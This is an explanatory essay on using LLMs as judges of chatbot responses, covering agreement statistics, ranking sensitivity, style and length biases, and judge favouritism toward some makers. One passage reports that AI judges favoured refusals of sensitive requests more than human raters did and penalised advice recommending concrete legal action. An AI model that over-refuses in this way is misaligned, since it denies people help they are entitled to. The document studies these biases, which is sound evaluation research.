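A judge that agrees with humans as well as they agree with each other on one task may not do so on another. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge decided whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. Its kappa with the human consensus was 0.17 to 0.36, depending on the examples in its prompt, compared with 0.69 among the human annotators. Overall acceptance rates didn't reveal this disagreement. With one set of examples, the judge accepted 58% of 200 answers and the humans accepted 56.5%, but the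 judge accepted 33 answers that the humans rejected and rejected 30 that they accepted.

Replacing many voters with one judge requires the further assumption that the judge's errors cancel out as the voters' do. Suppose that for every pair of responses, 80% of users prefer one and 20% prefer the other. Two random users then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. A judge that sides with the majority on 80% of pairs also agrees with a random user 68% of the time, as often as another user would. But a hundred voters would almost always identify the majority's choice, while a hundred calls to the judge would mostly repeat its mistakes on the other 20% of pairs. A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. One that always sided with the majority would agree with a random user 80% of the time, compared with 68% for two users.

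*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports an extreme example of errors that don't cancel out. Human readers compared 60 pairs of stories, each with one story by a reasoning model and one by a model without extended reasoning, and preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time. An ensemble of LLM judges preferred it in 59 of the 60 pairs. In the DeepSeek pairs, the readers leaned towards the non-reasoning model, V3, while the judges chose the reasoning model, R1, 95% of the time. The same evaluation method had agreed well with humans on the material its developers designed it for, so agreement on older candidates didn't guarantee agreement on newer ones.

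### Pooled labels and contested items

Many studies measure how closely a judge agrees with the median or average of several human ratings, then compare that with how closely individual raters agree with each other. This comparison makes judges look better than they are. Suppose five people rate a response 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Any two of them differ by 1.4 points on average, so a judge that gives a 3, one point below the median, seems to do better than a person. But each person is on average only 1.1 points from the median of the other four, which reduces the judge's advantage from 0.4 points to 0.1.

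He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made this correction for three sets of software texts: 1,163 summaries of code with three raters each, 400 commit messages (short notes that explain a change to a program) with six, and 124 pieces of code that nine students rated for readability. They held out each rater in turn and measured how well that person agreed with the median of the others. The table gives some of the results as Krippendorff's alpha:

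| Ratings and judge | Judge and median | Human and human | Held-out human and median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Reason given in commit message, GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same, contested messages only | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Content of Java summaries, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

In the first two rows, the judge scores above the usual human baseline but below the fairer one. The usual baseline can be low. For readability, the two raters barely agree, with an alpha of 0.23.

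He et al. sorted the items by how much the raters agreed. When six raters scored the reason given in commit messages, all six gave the same score to only 21% of the messages, and their scores differed by two points or more on half of the messages. On those contested messages, GPT-4's lead over a held-out human was small and not statistically significant, although it seemed far better than the human raters, with 0.63 against 0.40.

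GPT-4 Turbo kept a large lead over the held-out human on the most disputed code summaries, and He and colleagues traced this lead to how they had selected the summaries. A summary counts as disputed because these raters disagreed about it, so their agreement is bound to look poor, and any outsider may look better. To check this, the researchers put a human in the judge's role and selected summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. The human gained a similar apparent lead, while GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller.

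Sorting items by rater agreement exaggerates the judges' weakness on undisputed items too, because raters who all gave the same score agree perfectly by definition. When He and colleagues sorted commit messages without the held-out rater's score, human agreement on the clearest ones fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for describing the change and 0.76 for explaining it. GPT-4 still scored significantly lower on both.

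Newer judges didn't close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the original study's best judge in at most four of nine comparisons. But they used the original prompts, including the settings that worked best for the older judges, so prompts tuned for the newer judges might raise their scores.

He and colleagues offer a single measure, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), for evaluators who need one number. For each item, it uses the average distance between the judge and the raters (D), between one rater and another (C), and between a random scorer and the raters (R):

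HCA is the sum of w × (R − D) divided by the sum of w × (R − C), where w is R − C, or 0 if R − C is negative.

The measure gives about 0 to a judge that scores at random and 1 to a judge that is as close to the raters as they are to each other. It gives the most weight to items on which raters agree and excludes items on which they agree no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.79 when judging how well commit messages described a change, but −0.32, worse than random, when judging the conciseness of Java summaries.

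The statistical lesson applies to chatbots wherever several people rate the same response, because it concerns medians and selection rather than software. The gap may be a different size for chatbots, since software developers and chatbot users look for different things. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with individual raters, so pooling did not inflate the 85% agreement they reported. The method needs several ratings of the same item, so evaluators can't apply it to ordinary Arena votes.

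### How a few votes can change first place

A ranking based on tens of thousands of human votes can still depend on a few of them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, changed the top model in a Chatbot Arena dataset. Removing three changed one of the top five.

The researchers found the two votes by estimating how much each vote contributed to the gap between two chatbots, removing the most influential votes and refitting the Bradley–Terry model to confirm that the ranking changed. Both votes were losses by one GPT-4 version to much weaker chatbots, ranked 43rd and 45th. Unexpected losses have a large effect in the Bradley–Terry model. If a chatbot has a 95% chance of winning, a win raises its estimated strength in proportion to 0.05 and a loss lowers it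 in proportion to 0.95, so one loss cancels out 19 wins.

Removing two votes at random would almost never change the order. The top two models were also successive versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal strengths, so the swap made little practical difference. First place in this old dataset was close to a tie, but the result doesn't show that the whole ranking was unreliable. Similarly, in professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games (0.015%) is enough to change which team comes first.

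Rankings based on an LLM judge can also depend on very few comparisons. In a Chatbot Arena dataset judged by LLMs, removing 9 of 49,938 verdicts changed the top model. MT-Bench was much less sensitive, and its human ranking changed only after the removal of 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its carefully designed questions and expert raters may explain this, but its top two models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, may also have been further apart in strength.

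An evaluator who checks a judge against a human leaderboard should therefore give little weight to a swap between neighbours with nearly equal scores.

### Length, formatting and tone

Some disagreement between judges and people follows patterns, and the oldest known example is judges' preference for longer responses. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 responses that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which gave no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. Xu and colleagues also found that correcting for length brought GPT-4 Turbo's rankings much closer to those of Arena users.

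Newer judges differ in whether they prefer longer or shorter responses. *Judging the Judges* measured this preference on a scale where 0 means no preference. Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer responses by 0.24 to 0.44, GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones at −0.12. All of them usually chose a complete response over one that broke off early, so Claude Sonnet 4's preference for shorter responses did not extend to those with missing content. Replacing a Gemini judge with Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore lower the ranking of a chatbot that writes long responses, even if its responses stayed the same.

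Formatting had a larger effect in the same study. The judges' style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly favouring headings, bullet points and similar markup over plain paragraphs, while their position bias was at most 0.04.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper from researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for such patterns without starting from a list of known biases. It first searches cases where humans and judges disagreed for features that might explain the difference. It then takes cases where they agreed, rewrites a response to change one feature, and counts how often the judge reverses its verdict. Because the judge and the humans agreed before the rewrite, a purely cosmetic change should not affect the verdict, and a reversal moves the judge away from the human choice.

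According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the researchers drew on 1,830 cases of unanimous disagreement from five public datasets. They measured these average reversal rates for five features:

| Feature | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
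| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The average across all five is about 16%. GPT-4o was more sensitive to lists than the average judge, reversing 39.4% of its verdicts after a list rewrite. In a separate test, changing the length of a response reversed 36.6% of its verdicts. This can be consistent with its neutral result in *Judging the Judges* because reversals in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can with position bias.

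Some of the reversals may be reasonable, since turning a response into a comprehensive list can make it more complete or easier to use, and a human might change their vote too. The researchers also propose a correction that uses regression to estimate each feature's effect and subtracts it from the judge's preference. It requires no retraining and, as EconoTimes reports, undid about 31.8% of the shifts the biases had caused.

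GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its 39.4% may not describe the judges in use at the end of 2026. *Judging the Judges* has the closest results for later models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini, but it used a different measure, and those models are also more than a year behind the best current ones. The problem may persist. In October 2026, Google published guidance warning that judges favour longer answers and give too much weight to grammar and formatting, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

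A confident tone can also influence a judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes assertive wording among the twelve biases in its benchmark and reports that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them.

In ordinary preference data, it's hard to tell whether a judge missed an error or detected it and still preferred the response. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) removes this ambiguity by using questions with known answers, so a judge that picks the wrong answer has made a mistake. In its formatting test, the wrong answer has equations, step headings and labels, while the right one is plain text. A similar test covers confidence.

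Judges and people also value different things in advice. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compared three LLM judges with human annotators on more than 27,000 pairs of responses. The judges favoured refusals of sensitive requests more than people did, as well as detail and formality in academic advice, and concreteness and empathy in responses about new situations. They were less favourable than people to legal advice that recommended active steps such as calling the police or filing a lawsuit. In the deposit example, such a judge might mark Alder down for suggesting small-claims court, even if that is the advice the tenant needs.

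### When the voter may be wrong

A disagreement between a judge and a voter doesn't show which of them is wrong. Voters are most likely to be wrong about facts they can't check. A tenant who doesn't know the law may vote for Birch because its answer is kind and thorough, and only later discover that the deadline it gave was wrong. A judge with the correct deadline in its prompt is more likely to catch the error.

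Human raters can also be swayed by presentation. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, tested whether human raters and LLMs overlook misinformation, and whether they are swayed by signs of authority or a response's attractive appearance. Not every disagreement with the human vote should therefore count as an error by the judge.

In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's explanation when its verdict differed from theirs. The raters considered the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some had probably missed something, but they saw an argument for only one side, and a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. It would be better to show raters arguments for both responses without revealing which one GPT-4 had chosen.

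The two influential Arena votes may be another case. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 examine them, and it classified both as different from what a typical user would prefer. That doesn't necessarily make them mistaken, because the voter may have wanted a short answer or a particular tone that the weaker model happened to provide. On such matters of taste, a judge can be right about what most users would choose without showing that the voter chose wrongly.

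## What happens to a ranking when the judge is replaced

Replacing one judge with another changes many individual verdicts. This does not matter to someone who only wants to rank chatbots, as long as the order stays the same. Many evaluators count on a judge's errors to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, so that rankings can agree well even when individual verdicts often differ.

### Why errors might average out

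The argument has three premises: the judge's errors don't favour any candidate, the evaluator collects many comparisons, and the gaps between candidates are large enough.

Suppose voters prefer Alder to Birch in 60% of comparisons. A judge agrees with them 65% of the time, and its errors are random, so it is equally likely to reverse a win by either chatbot. It keeps 65% of Alder's wins and gives Alder 35% of Birch's, which makes Alder's share of the verdicts

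0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.53.

Alder still comes first, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from 10 points to 3. Random errors shrink a lead because the stronger chatbot has more wins to lose. If voters give a candidate the share h, and the judge agrees with them at the rate a, the judge gives the candidate the share

0.5 + (2a − 1) × (h − 0.5).

Here 2a − 1 is 0.3, so the judge preserves 30% of any lead.

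A smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. The 95% margin of error for a share near one half is about 0.98 / √n, where n is the number of comparisons. It is 10 points at 96 comparisons and 3 points at about 1,070, so the evaluator needs about eleven times as many verdicts from this judge as votes from people.

If the judge also leans towards Birch by five points, Alder's share drops to 48% and Birch comes first. Collecting more comparisons can't correct this. At about 2,400 comparisons, the margin of error falls to 2 points and Birch's false lead starts to look statistically significant.

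The agreement rate need not reveal the lean. These are the two cases for 200 comparisons, of which voters gave Alder 120:

| Judge's errors | Alder's wins reversed | Birch's wins reversed | Agreement with voters | Alder's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42 of 120 | 28 of 80 | 65% | 53% |
| Leaning towards Birch | 47 of 120 | 23 of 80 | 65% | 48% |

The judge makes 70 errors in both cases. Five of them fall on Alder instead of Birch, and the winner changes.

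### When errors favour one candidate

The direction of a judge's errors can matter more than their number. *Favi-Score* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which people prefer each of two systems 100 times and call another 100 comparisons ties. An automatic rater that turns ten of one system's losses into wins puts that system ahead by 110 to 90. A rater that makes ten such errors in each direction makes twice as many errors but correctly leaves the systems tied at 100 to 100. The Favi-Score is the average change in the winning margin per error. It is 2 when every error turns a loss into a win for the same system, and 0 when the errors balance.

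*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how far a judge's errors can distort a ranking when they favour some candidates over others. If a judge is right on a share r of items and all its errors favour one candidate, that candidate's score is too high by 1 − r. A rival's score can be too low by the same amount, so the agreement rate guarantees the right order only when the candidates' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At the 85% agreement that GPT-4 reached on MT-Bench, the gap must exceed 30 percentage points. For two candidates 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99%.

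Most judges will overrate some answers and underrate others, and a judge that overrates every candidate equally leaves their order intact. But Dorner and colleagues describe a plausible situation in which the ranking reverses completely. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing the candidates' answers with its own. The judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. One candidate gets 90 right and another gets 85, and both totals include the judge's 80. The better candidate matches the judge on those 80 and on the 10 that both get wrong, so it scores 90. The weaker candidate matches the judge on the same 80 and on 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. A candidate loses a point each time it avoids one of the judge's mistakes. This is a particular risk for evaluators who use an older model to judge newer, better ones.

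### What JuStRank found

The main evidence that averaging works in practice comes from *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), an IBM Research study. It tested 48 judges on the responses of 63 chatbots to the 500 requests of Arena-Hard, which produced 1.5 million scores. Forty of the judges were combinations of ten language models with four prompt formats, and the other eight were reward models, which are trained to give responses a numerical score. The study compared each judge's ranking of the chatbots with one based on Chatbot Arena votes.

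The best judge, Qwen2.5 72B with a verbal scale from "very bad" to "very good", reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, so it ordered about 9% of chatbot pairs differently from the voters. With Bradley–Terry rankings, 45 of the 48 judges had a tau between 0.63 and 0.82. Most judges available in 2024 could therefore reproduce the rough order of a long list of chatbots.

Mistral Large had the lowest tau in that comparison, 0.37, when the researchers asked it whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the response's score. The same model reached 0.81 with the verbal scale. Overall, the choice of model affected tau the most, followed by the prompt format. The method of turning scores into a ranking made no significant difference.

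Judges that were better at choosing between individual responses on another benchmark, RewardBench, were not always better at ranking chatbots. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* when they used the same human labels for both tests. Evaluators who choose a judge by its accuracy on individual pairs may therefore miss the one that ranks chatbots best.

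JuStRank also found that many judges consistently overrated or underrated the same chatbots. Most judges strongly favoured Athene-70B and often ranked it first. Voters ranked an older GPT-4 version 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Replacing one judge with another would often not have exposed these shared errors. The judges that treated individual chatbots most unevenly also tended to produce the worst rankings.

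Some judges exaggerated the gaps between chatbots, whereas random errors would have shrunk them. When voters preferred one chatbot about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B usually preferred it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues suggest that voters' differing tastes may pull human win rates towards 50%, or that judges may use shortcuts to recognise responses from strong models.

The voters and judges in JuStRank saw different requests, although the researchers chose sets with similar content. The 63 chatbots also ranged from weak to strong, so many of the gaps between them were large.

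### Close pairs and distant pairs

To test judges on closely matched models, Gao and colleagues had 12 judges rank 18 models, then recalculated tau using only pairs with similar Arena ratings. They left out pairs whose human confidence intervals overlapped, so voters had clearly preferred one model in every remaining pair. Agreement still fell sharply for almost all judges. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's requests, tau dropped by about 0.25 for models within roughly 40 rating points of each other.

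On Arena's scale, a model rated 40 points above another should win about 56% of the time. A judge with 65% agreement and random errors would pick the stronger model less than 52% of the time, and it takes more than 3,000 comparisons to distinguish that rate from an even split.

Brocai and Becker explain in *Pair Difficulty Matters* why errors on close pairs still have little effect on a long ranking. In the earlier example, where Alder, Birch and Cedar have Bradley–Terry strengths of 6, 4 and 1, Alder is 1.5 times as likely to beat Birch as to lose to it, and 6 times as likely to beat Cedar as to lose to it. A wrong verdict between Alder and Birch is therefore almost as compatible with the true strengths as a right one, but a wrong verdict between Alder and Cedar is strong evidence for the wrong strengths.

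In one simulation, every judge agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs, but the judges made their errors on different pairs. The more a judge's errors fell on pairs that were far apart in quality, the worse its ranking was. A judge that recognises clear differences but decides close calls by length can therefore produce a much better ranking than a judge with the opposite pattern and the same agreement rate.

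Six small judges also ranked 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand and 200 student essays by quality. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs when the order of the two texts was swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet both judges' rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs but only 0.25 with consistency on close pairs, which was not statistically significant.

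These judges ranked texts written by people, and the largest had 14 billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to strong judges of chatbot responses. The reasoning about distant pairs should still apply, because it follows from the Bradley–Terry model. But it gives little reassurance to a developer choosing between two versions of one chatbot, because those versions are a close pair.

### Different judges on the same responses

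Two recent studies gave the same responses to several judges and compared the resulting rankings. Neither study had human votes on those responses, so the studies show how much the ranking depends on the judge, but not which judge is right.

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models score their own and each other's responses. On MT-Bench, four of the five models came first or tied for first under at least one judge. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions, four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order. The researchers suggest that MindEval's specific criteria leave less room for judges' preferences about style. Most judges also gave the models more widely spaced scores on MindEval, which makes the order less likely to change with the judge.

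These judges differed in how they scored particular candidates as well as in general strictness, which alone can't change a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Gemini 3 Flash an average of 8.68 out of 10 on MT-Bench and Qwen 2.5 7B only 5.99. As a judge, Qwen gave both candidates 8.02.

Ayyagari compared the rankings of ten chatbots under four judges, using Kendall's tau to measure agreement. On Arena-Hard, tau was 0.87 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 0.42 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ordered about 13 of the 45 pairs differently. Tau was 0.78 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, successive versions of the same judge. Repeated runs of the same judge had average taus of 0.90 to 0.98, so random variation explains only part of these differences. The judges mostly agreed on which chatbots were strong and which were weak, but disagreed about the order of those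 in the middle.

On AlpacaEval, the three judges with complete results agreed more closely than on Arena-Hard, with a tau of 0.87 to 0.96. One possible reason is that a length limit cut off some of the Arena-Hard answers, which the judges may have penalised differently.

Ayyagari also checked 15 orderings that one would expect from model generations, price tiers or public leaderboards. Twelve held in all ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, but only eight of them held in every run with every judge. Of the other four, one failed in only one run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge. For the remaining three, including Claude Opus 4.5 against Claude Opus 4.1, different judges consistently named different winners.

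### Han and Kim's test against Arena votes

Han and Kim gave judges the same responses that Arena users had voted on, so the judges' verdicts and rankings can be compared directly with the users'. They started with 135,634 comparisons from April to July 2025 and selected nine chatbots that had often been compared with each other. The main sample has 4,000 comparisons across 33 of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots, or about 120 per pair. Five judges from three makers evaluated every comparison with the responses in both orders.

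The researchers preregistered the prompt, sample, hypotheses and analysis before they collected the main verdicts. Their first hypothesis, based on the averaging argument, was that the median kappa with individual votes would be below 0.6 but the median tau with the human ranking would be above 0.8.

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Pairs in the wrong order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
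| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The median kappa was 0.22, as low as predicted, but the median tau was only 0.67, so the hypothesis failed. Assuming the judges picked the two positions about equally often, Flash-Lite matched about 60% of votes, or 70% when it chose a side, and Luna matched about 42%, or 54% when it chose a side, which is hardly better than chance. Luna reversed 15 of the 36 pairs, while a random order would reverse 18 on average. The results were similar for English and non-English requests.

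Whether the hypothesis fails depends heavily on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. If Luna had put no more than three pairs in the wrong order, the median tau would have been above 0.8. Han and Kim can't tell whether the model or the setting caused its poor result. Haiku also ran without reasoning and tied for the best ranking, but some models may depend on reasoning more than others. The median tau of the other four judges is 0.78, which is below the threshold by less than one reversed pair would change a judge's tau.

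The registered plan included a sixth judge, a cheap model with open weights. Han and Kim dropped it after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges, because they did not open the hosting account it required. The first hypothesis would have failed even with this judge, since a perfect ranking from it would have raised the median tau only to 0.78. But it could have changed the later results about pairs of cheap judges.

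The difference between the better and worse judges doesn't depend on Luna. Haiku and Flash-Lite, two cheap models, matched voters better on both measures than Opus and Sonnet, the larger Anthropic models. They therefore predict what Arena users like more accurately, but they aren't necessarily better at recognising correct answers, since the larger models may apply different criteria from casual voters.

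### How a low kappa can accompany a good ranking

Haiku agreed poorly with individual votes but ranked the chatbots in almost the same order as the voters did, using about 120 comparisons per pair. The judge with random errors in the earlier example would have needed about 1,070 comparisons for a single pair. In that example, every disagreement was the judge's error, but individual votes are also an unreliable measure of what most users prefer.

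Suppose that for each request, 65% of users would choose one response and 35% the other, and that Alder wrote the more popular response to five of every six requests. Alder then gets 5/6 × 0.65 + 1/6 × 0.35 = 60% of the votes, as before. A judge that always picks the more popular response agrees with a single random voter only 65% of the time. With the responses in random positions, its kappa is 0.30. But it prefers Alder in 83% of comparisons, so Alder's lead is much easier to see:

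| Source | Agreement with a single vote | Alder's share | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with random errors | 65% | 53% | about 1,070 |
| Human votes | 55% | 60% | about 96 |
| Judge that picks the popular response | 65% | 83% | about 9 |

The two judges have the same kappa against voters' single votes, even though one needs over a hundred times as many comparisons as the other. The example would also explain why some judges in JuStRank gave strong chatbots higher win rates than voters did.

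Han and Kim's results on sample size suggest that Haiku and Flash-Lite are closer to the judge that picks the popular response. For each pair of chatbots, they drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 or 100 comparisons, and looked for the smallest size at which at least 95% of the samples gave the same winner as the full set of human votes. The table covers the 23 pairs in which one chatbot had at least 60% of the votes:

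| Source | 25 were enough | 50 | 100 | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. The test even favored the human votes, because it used the winner of those same votes as the right answer.

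The other three judges failed to reach the voters' result on 6 to 16 pairs. Their win rates on these pairs were on the wrong side of 50% or too close to it, as with the judge that gave Alder 48%. Where the win rate is on the wrong side, more verdicts would only confirm the error. Han and Kim had predicted that judges would typically need at most twice as many verdicts as votes, and this held for every judge except Luna. However, the prediction was about the median pair, so it does not account for the pairs that Sonnet and Opus never got right.

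### Checking a conclusion with a second judge

An evaluator without human votes can't measure any of this, but might repeat the comparison with a judge from another maker. Han and Kim tested this check with the three cheap judges, using the 23 pairs in which the human votes showed a statistically significant winner. They counted a judge as reaching a conclusion when the win rate from its verdicts differed significantly from 50%, and counted that conclusion as repeated only if both judges picked the same winner.

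| Source | Pairs with a conclusion, of 23 | Conclusions that matched the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Sonnet | 19 | 17 |
| Opus | 17 | 15 |

On average, 90% of conclusions repeated by a second judge matched the voters, compared with 80% of conclusions from one cheap judge. This supported the second hypothesis, but the whole improvement came from removing Luna's mistakes. Adding a second judge to Luna would have helped a lot, while checking Haiku's 23 conclusions with Luna would have removed 15 correct ones and kept the only wrong one. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on every pair, including the one they both got wrong.

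An evaluator who has only the verdicts can't tell these situations apart. Frequent disagreement between judges shows that at least one of them differs from the voters, but not which one. Agreement is reassuring only if the judges don't make the same mistake.

The judges often disagreed with voters on the same comparisons. In the 2,351 comparisons where all three cheap judges chose a side, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. Shared bias may explain some of this overlap, but unusual votes would also produce it, because when a voter picks the response that most people would reject, every judge that follows the majority disagrees with that voter. Unusual votes probably explain much of the overlap, since the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion across the 23 pairs, where the quirks of individual voters largely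 average out.

The table also shows that the low tau of Opus and Sonnet partly reflects close calls. Each put six pairs in the wrong order, but reached the wrong conclusion on only two of the pairs with a clear human winner. In many of their other disagreements with the voters, the judge, the voters or both showed no significant preference.

### Which makers' chatbots the judges favoured

With nine chatbots, tau can't show whether a judge's errors are random. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same tie and agreement rates as the real ones but with random errors, and every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. So they also compared the scores that each judge and the voters gave each maker's chatbots. The table shows the difference in average score in percentage points, where a win counts as 100, a tie as 50 and a loss as 0. A positive number means the judge was more favourable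 than the voters.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

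Voters ranked two Google and two OpenAI models in the top four places, followed by Alibaba's and Mistral's, with Anthropic's three models last. Haiku and Flash-Lite exaggerated this order, giving the leaders more wins than the voters did and Anthropic's models fewer. Random errors can't easily produce this pattern, because they would pull every candidate's score towards 50%. We would expect it from judges that usually pick the more popular response, and it leaves the ranking almost unchanged. Flash-Lite's preference for Google's models is therefore only weak evidence that it favours its own maker, since Haiku shows nearly the same preference.

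The Opus, Sonnet and Luna judges departed from the voters' ranking by favouring Anthropic's models. Opus and Sonnet both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. Luna, an OpenAI model, favoured Anthropic's chatbots far more than the other two did and marked down every other maker's, including OpenAI's. This bias explains much of Luna's poor agreement with the voters, but an evaluator who checked only whether judges favour their own maker's models would miss it.

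## Large judge models and their smaller siblings

AI companies usually sell several models at different sizes and prices. An evaluator may switch from a large judge to a smaller sibling to save money, but the smaller model can score the same chatbots differently. It isn't necessarily the worse judge. In Han and Kim's test, Claude Haiku 4.5's chatbot rankings were closer to Arena voters' than those of the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

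### Leniency, compression and a different standard

Suppose a large judge and a small one score the same 200 responses from each of three chatbots on a scale from 1 to 5, with these averages:

| Judge | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large judge | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Small judge | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

The small judge's scores are 0.8 points higher on average. Its best and worst chatbots are 0.2 points apart instead of 1.1, and it puts Birch ahead of Alder. Three kinds of difference could contribute to this. The next table applies each one alone to the large judge's averages:

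| Change | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency: add 0.5 to every score | 4.7 | 4.5 | 3.6 | same order, same gaps |
| Compression: halve every distance from 4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.55 | same order, smaller gaps |
| Different standard: more credit for a kind tone | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.1 | new order |

Leniency matters only when there is a minimum score. If the minimum is 4, Cedar fails under the large judge and passes under the small one. *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, gives a real example of leniency with judges from two model families. The stricter judge gave three chatbots lower averages (8.63, 8.00 and 7.47) than the other judge did, but both judges ranked the chatbots in the same order.

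Judges often give whole numbers, so compressing their scores can leave responses of different quality tied, even if the random variation in the scores shrinks by the same factor. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) measured this on pairs in which GPT-4 had preferred one response. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, the same in 42.5% and lower in 7.4%. InternLM2.5, with 20 billion parameters, gave ties in 69% of pairs. When it did give different scores, it agreed with GPT-4 only 55% of the time, compared with 87% for Llama, so compression was not its only problem.

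Only a different standard changes the true order, and the small judge's swap of Alder and Birch is weak evidence of one. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

0.6 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.06,

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.06, or about 0.12. Birch's lead of 0.1 is within that margin, while Alder's lead of 0.2 under the large judge is outside it. The small judge may therefore see no difference between the two. It would take about 280 responses per chatbot for a lead of 0.1 to become significant. The small judge can't reliably separate Alder from Cedar either, although the large judge puts them 1.1 points apart.

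This calculation treats the two sets of scores as independent. If both chatbots answered the same requests, the evaluator should calculate the margin from the difference on each request. That margin is usually smaller because a hard request lowers both scores.

### Sibling judges compared

*Reliability without Validity* tested several pairs of siblings against the human preferences in MT-Bench and against JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with labels for objective correctness. The table gives each judge's kappa with those labels:

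| Siblings | MT-Bench, larger | MT-Bench, smaller | JudgeBench, larger | JudgeBench, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
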